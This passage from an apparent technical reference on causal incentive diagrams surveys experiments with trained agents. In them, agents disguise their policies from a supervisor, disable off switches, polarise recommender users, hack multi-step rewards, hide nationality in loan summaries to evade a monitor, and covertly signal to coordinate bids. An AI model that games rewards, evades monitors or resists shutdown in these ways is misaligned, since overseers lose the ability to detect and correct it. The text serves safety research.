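Hammond and colleagues find a graphical test for another relation by identifying the probabilities that determine the agent's list of rules, then using a known graph test to check whether a given mechanism can affect any of them. A softmax agent's rules depend on the probabilities of utility given each decision and observation. Strategic relevance depends on the same probabilities, so the same test should apply. The results can still differ in a particular game. For example, raising a payoff gap from 0.5 to 0.6 leaves the best response unchanged, but a softmax agent at temperature 0.1 chooses the better action slightly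 more often.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) lets an intervention replace the relation itself. An analyst could therefore switch one agent from best response to softmax and calculate how the others would adapt. The paper also lets each agent know about some interventions and not others before choosing its rule. Earlier work assumed that either all agents knew about an intervention or none did.

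The analyst still has to find out which relation describes the system. In the mechanised diagrams of Ward and colleagues, an arrow between mechanisms means that retraining after a change in one would change the other, with the rest held fixed. For example, training a neural network would produce different weights if people rewarded different behaviour, so an arrow runs from the feedback rule to the mechanism for the network's internals. Finding such arrows by experiment requires retraining the system under altered conditions. Hammond and colleagues also assume that every agent knows the true distributions in the game, whereas a learner has only estimates of them. A relation for a trained system would therefore have to include both the data it learned from and how it chooses.

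## Experiments with trained agents, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, researchers have built environments simple enough to work out which policy earns the most, trained agents in them, and checked whether the agents acted on the incentives. Much of this work used simple tables of values or small neural networks. Since 2025, researchers have also used language models.

### An incentive that the learning algorithm hides

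Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish whether an incentive is present from whether it affects a learner. They define an incentive as present if some behaviour would improve performance, and as revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. An incentive is hidden if it is present but the learner acts as though it were not. The graphical criteria test only whether an incentive is present.

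Krueger and colleagues studied learners that improve their scores by changing their own future data. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks could do better by driving away the users whose clicks are hardest to predict.

One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
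|---|---|---|
| defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's current reward by 0.5 and lowers its next reward by 1, whatever the agent did before. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. Krueger and colleagues set the training to count only the current reward, so the agent should learn to defect. In a diagram of this problem, the current reward is the only utility node. The current move affects the situation at the next step, but no path leads from that situation to the current reward, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on the next situation.

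Krueger and colleagues first trained agents with REINFORCE, a method that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. These agents almost never learned to cooperate. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The rewards stayed the same, and each learner still counted only its current reward. But in large populations with frequent replacement, agents often learned to cooperate.

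Part of the reason is that selection can reward results over a longer period than the learners optimise for. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection step with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised total reward over several steps. Cooperation appeared again, and it disappeared when this layer maximised reward over only one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with replacement at every step. Krueger and colleagues suspect that this happens because an agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated as well, which raises its current reward, so selection favours it.

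The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Krueger and colleagues ran it 30 times, again counting only the current reward, with a random action 10% of the time. In 10 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, and both estimates hovered around −0.07. In the other 20, they settled at about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. In the cooperative runs, when the agent switches to defecting, the first defection earns 0.5 and each later one earns −0.5. The estimate for defecting then falls back to the level of the estimate for cooperating, and the agent returns to cooperation. This result is fragile, because the agents always learned to defect without a special starting point that included one invented memory of a bad defection.

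Population-based training adds a second optimiser, whose diagram can have a path from the current move through the next situation to a later reward. A diagram of the inner learner alone omits this path, just as the separate diagrams of the actor and the critic omitted their combined behaviour. Q-learning adds no such path. Its cooperative runs fall short of the best policy for the current reward, with a regret of 0.5 at every cooperative step, but an observer could easily mistake them for runs of an agent that plans ahead.

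To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that each cooperative move benefited a different learner from the one that made it. Cooperation fell to near its original level, although when 10 learners were rotated at every step, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy did not work in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, which has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Showing an article there increases interest in its topic, and users come back more often when they like the top article. Every recommender therefore changes its users, whatever its incentives. Over 20 matched pairs of runs, population-based training raised accuracy faster and made users' interests change faster and further. When the researchers compared recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training caused a larger shift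 than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and a smaller one below it. They conclude that only fairly strong learners could use the incentive.

### Four algorithms and a supervisor

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents that cannot always carry out the action they choose, for example because a supervisor overrides it. Such an agent might avoid interference by steering towards situations where the supervisor has less control, or by disguising its policy so that the supervisor sees no reason to step in.

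Langlois and Everitt drew influence diagrams of the problem that each learning algorithm in effect solves, which can differ from the real environment. They then identified which kinds of avoidance each diagram allows.

- **Evolution strategies** try out whole policies and keep those with a high total reward. Their diagram admits both steering and disguise.
- **Q-learning** assumes that it can take its best action at the next step. Its diagram leaves out the supervisor's effect and admits neither.
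- **Virtual Sarsa** assumes that the next action will be the one its own policy picks. Its diagram also admits neither.
- **Empirical Sarsa** learns from the next action that actually takes place. It accounts for interference at later steps but not at the current one, so its diagram admits steering but not disguise.

To test these predictions, they built an environment with a flaw in its reward. The agent chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, but ends up in the other place 10% of the time. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either place. If the agent reaches reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent gets −3.

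All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended in the policy shown. The average rewards follow from the payoffs and the 10% chance of ending up in the other place.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
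| evolution strategies | reality | completes the task | exploits | 2.7 |
| an honest policy, for comparison | reality | completes the task | completes the task | 1.8 |

All the predictions were correct. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervisor but did not disguise its policy. Evolution strategies did best by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Q-learning did not learn to avoid the supervisor's check. When the supervisor replaces an exploit with an abort, Q-learning lowers its value estimate for the abort that took place, so its estimate for exploiting stays high.

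An analyst who drew only the real environment would have flagged a response incentive for the supervisor's rule, whichever algorithm the designers used. The environment does have that incentive, since the best policy without a supervisor would exploit the flaw everywhere. Q-learning does not act on it, and its regret is 2.7 − (−2.6) = 5.3. More training would not help because the algorithm has already converged. Langlois and Everitt argue that this failure may be the best outcome for the designers, because an agent that openly tries to exploit a flaw reveals it to the supervisor.

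The algorithms also differed in two grid worlds from earlier safety research. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Over 15 runs each, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa mostly left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Both behaviors depend on whether an algorithm takes changes to its actions into account, so one that leaves the switch alone also drinks the whisky. Some Virtual Sarsa runs wavered late in the off-switch task, which Langlois and Everitt attributed to a fixed learning rate.

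Other researchers had earlier seen Q-learning ignore interference while Sarsa did not, and suggested that the difference was whether an algorithm learns from the choices of its current policy. The results for Virtual Sarsa contradict this explanation, because it does learn from those choices but behaves like Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt's convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply when the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every situation, so they do not automatically extend to large neural networks.

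### Recommenders that polarise their users

The recommender in this reference's first example changes opinions with a single choice of posts. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) diagrams a system that makes a long series of recommendations. Each one may change the user's hidden interests, which affect later clicks and therefore later rewards. Because of this path, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's interests.

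Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable if the system can influence users' interests in a way that raises its expected reward, which requires more than a path in the diagram. They say a system exploits user tampering if its policy differs anywhere from the one the same training would have produced had recommendations never changed anyone's interests. This second definition resembles Ward and colleagues' behavioural test for intention, since both compare what an agent learned with what it would have learned in a changed world.

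In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the system recommends 30 articles to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns reward when the user clicks. Articles from the opposing side gradually make left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on studies of social media in which contact with opposing views increased polarisation, but they describe their version as greatly simplified.

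| Simulated user | Chance of clicking left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Polarising a user can increase the total number of clicks. If the system shows a strong left user only left-wing articles and the user's interest does not change, the expected total is 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If showing 8 right-wing articles were enough to raise the user's interest to the limit, the expected total would be 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks. Polarising the user would still produce more clicks if it took 16 articles.

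Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning system on users drawn at random from the five and evaluated it over 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked, before returning to left-wing ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that the system tampered with every user except the centrist.

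The same arrows cover all five users, but the simulation's polarising effect applies only to the four who lean left or right, not to the centrist. If nothing else in the simulation changes the centrist's interests, the flag is a false alarm for that user and correct for the other four.

The training method limits how far this result applies to real recommenders. Commercial systems are more likely to use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the values. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the older method, which stores the values in a table, because it provably converges to the optimal policy, whereas a deep system might have settled on a good policy that does not tamper with users. Their experiment shows that tampering is optimal in this simulation and that a learner guaranteed to converge learns to tamper, but it does not show how often a learner without that guarantee would.

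### Agents that run past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned a reward. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

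Langosco and colleagues did not draw an influence diagram, but in one drawn for the new levels, touching the coin lies on the path to reward and reaching the far wall does not. The agents pursue the wall instead of the coin, although the diagram shows an incentive to touch the coin and none to reach the wall. This fits Turner's argument that training strengthens whatever accompanied reward. In the training levels, moving right earned as much as seeking the coin, so both policies had the same regret.

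When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and raising that percentage reduced the misses further. With 2% random levels, a policy that ignored the coin would have lost at most 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points per level on average, out of a possible 10. Turner and Christiano disagree about whether training responds to small differences between reward and its stand-ins, and in this experiment it responded to a difference of at most 2%.

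A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues gave contrary evidence. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere inside a region around the corner. These agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though this reduced their reward in training.

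In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. At test time it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Both choices fit the training reward equally well, so no one could have predicted the agent's preference for colour over shape from the reward alone.

A game with keys and chests is closer to an instrumental control incentive. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key, so a diagram would have a path from the agent's decisions through its keys to its reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. With three chests and six keys, for example, the last three keys add no reward. The agent had learned to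 value keys in themselves, and it kept collecting them after it no longer had an instrumental incentive to do so.

Later studies reproduced the CoinRun result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin placed at random within the rightmost 20% of a level went for it anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and compared it with an agent that kept learning in the new levels without reward information. It reports that the second agent generalised to the correct goal. More varied reward is therefore probably not the only remedy.

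### A training method designed from the graph

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) derived a prediction from the criterion and then trained agents. Few training experiments use the criterion as directly. They studied multi-step reward hacks, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action with all the rewards that follow it. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits each action with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing what the action led to.

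In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward is a utility node. Paths run from an action through each later state to these rewards, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward. In the MONA diagram, later rewards are not utility nodes, so only the current state, the current reward and the overseer's approval meet the criterion. Farquhar and colleagues note that this leaves the agent with an incentive to manipulate the overseer.

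They state in their theorem that each agent "has" the incentives, but for the flagged incentives the criterion shows only that the diagram admits them. They also describe the concept informally as what an agent could gain by controlling a variable directly. That is value of control, a different concept, but their proof uses the correct criterion.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, giving both the same rewards at each step.

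In the first experiment, a language model turned a programming problem into test cases and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Over 10 runs, the model given ordinary training learned to write correct but very easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the full problem. It earned more measured reward than the model trained with MONA but scored lower on separate, high-quality tests. Models trained with both methods tried this multi-step hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

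The second environment used loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. If each correct decision earns 1, a model that uses only cash flow earns 0.7 per decision on average, and learning the nationality as well adds 0.3.

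Over five runs, ordinary training produced higher scores than would have been possible without using nationality, while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The model had learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described an English applicant, whose loan it was supposed to reject, more negatively than a Welsh applicant with the same finances. To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the correct decision the same. The score fell sharply under ordinary training and hardly changed under MONA. This kind of intervention also defines a response incentive, so the measure matches the theory unusually well.

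The monitor had little effect. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid them. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third environment was a grid world with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each block it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The episode ended when the camera detected a block entering the hole. The agent could get both blocks in by first pushing one in front of the camera, and the extra reward made this worthwhile if it took fewer than 100 additional steps. An agent that optimised only one step ahead did not block the camera, while agents with longer horizons did.

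### When the prediction changes with the graph

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version of MONA that should fail. They passed each loan summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the result of that copy's decision as the approval, instead of asking an overseer to predict whether the summary would be useful. This adds a path from the summary through the decision to the approval, which is a utility node. The criterion therefore flags the decision, and the trained model again hid nationality in its summaries. The model still optimised only one step at a time, so a short horizon alone had not been enough to protect the earlier version.

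An auction experiment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results went against their expectations. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each knew the highest price it should pay. They could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. Farquhar and colleagues expected agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to discover this, and agents trained with MONA not to. The agents did try to coordinate, sometimes by hiding their price limits in the size of their first bids, and their rewards briefly rose. But under both methods they ended up bidding to their limits. Farquhar and colleagues blame the learning set-up, which had longer episodes and several agents learning at once. The agents had an incentive to coordinate and tried to do so, but the behaviour did not last through training.

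Farquhar and colleagues stress that removing an incentive may not remove the behaviour. A short-sighted agent might take an action for its immediate reward that happens to set up a later hack. A model might also have learned to hack rewards in earlier training. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that if developers trained many MONA agents and kept those with the highest total reward, the process as a whole would again optimise for later rewards.

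### Language models and the goals people give them

An agent can fail to follow an incentive because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate these causes by measuring how far a model uses its abilities towards a given goal. The four main tasks require the model to combine several abilities.

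For example, suppose a perfect agent would score 1 on such a task. Tests of a model's separate abilities imply that it could score 0.9, but it scores 0.6. Its regret is 0.4, of which 0.1 comes from missing ability and 0.3 from ability that it did not use. The regret bound in the previous section does not separate these two parts, because it compares a policy with the best possible one. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* found that most of the models it tested from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed, so an analyst who assumed that each model fully used its abilities would have been wrong about most of them.

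*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that an agent that consistently fails a behavioural test may be pursuing the goal but lack the ability to reach it. The paper reports experiments that changed an agent's environment in controlled ways and examined its internal activations for information about the goal. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required an intermediate goal. But irrelevant features that looked like goals influenced its behaviour. If those features truly had no bearing on the task, they influenced a working agent in a way that a graph-based test would not flag.

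In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, a preprint dated November 2026, Su uses "incentive" to mean something a company gives a personal AI agent, such as a larger computing budget in return for good work. Su argues that such an arrangement can affect behaviour only if the agent's policy uses it. The graphical criterion for response incentives similarly requires a path into the decision.

Su tested two language models on 60 tasks in 240 runs. Presenting a task in motivating language had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that allocated more computing resources raised the success rate on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100% (p = 0.008), at 4.8 times the cost. At that price, the extra resources would produce more successes for the same money only if the success rate without them were below 1 / 4.8 = 21%.

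A model with more resources can succeed more often without responding to any incentive, so the higher success rate does not show that the models worked harder for a reward. Su also reports that a full incentive scheme reduced false claims of success from 33.3% to 11.5%, but this was in a simulation whose agents were designed to respond to incentives. Su says that the work does not analyse an existing causal graph, and it does not test the graphical criteria.

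### Which results test the criterion

Experiments can test whether a diagram predicts how trained agents will behave, provided that researchers derive the prediction from the diagram and the agents could have behaved differently. Experiments cannot refute the criterion's soundness or completeness, because both are theorems.

By this standard, the best evidence comes from Langlois and Everitt and from Farquhar and colleagues. In both, the diagram showed an incentive for a behaviour under one training method but not under another, and the agents' behaviour differed accordingly. The loan experiment with the frozen model is especially informative because it changed the diagram while keeping the short-sighted training, and the behaviour changed too. The auctions are counterevidence, because the diagram showed an incentive that training did not follow.

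Kasirzadeh and Evans also started from a diagram, but it only flagged users' interests, leaving open whether the system would tamper with them. The functions in their simulation determined whether it would, and their Q-learning result tests whether a convergent algorithm finds the policy those functions favour. Krueger and colleagues kept the rewards fixed and varied the learning algorithm, while Langosco and colleagues varied the training levels. Both studies therefore test the training method, and their results do not depend on any graphical criterion. The language-model evaluations measure how existing models use their abilities or resources, and do not compare the models' behaviour with a diagram.

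A direct test for false alarms would train the same kind of agent on two specified models that have the same arrows, only one of which has the incentive. The two weekend recommenders from the first section would be suitable. The closest case among these experiments is Kasirzadeh and Evans's centrist user, but their recommender used a single policy for all five users.
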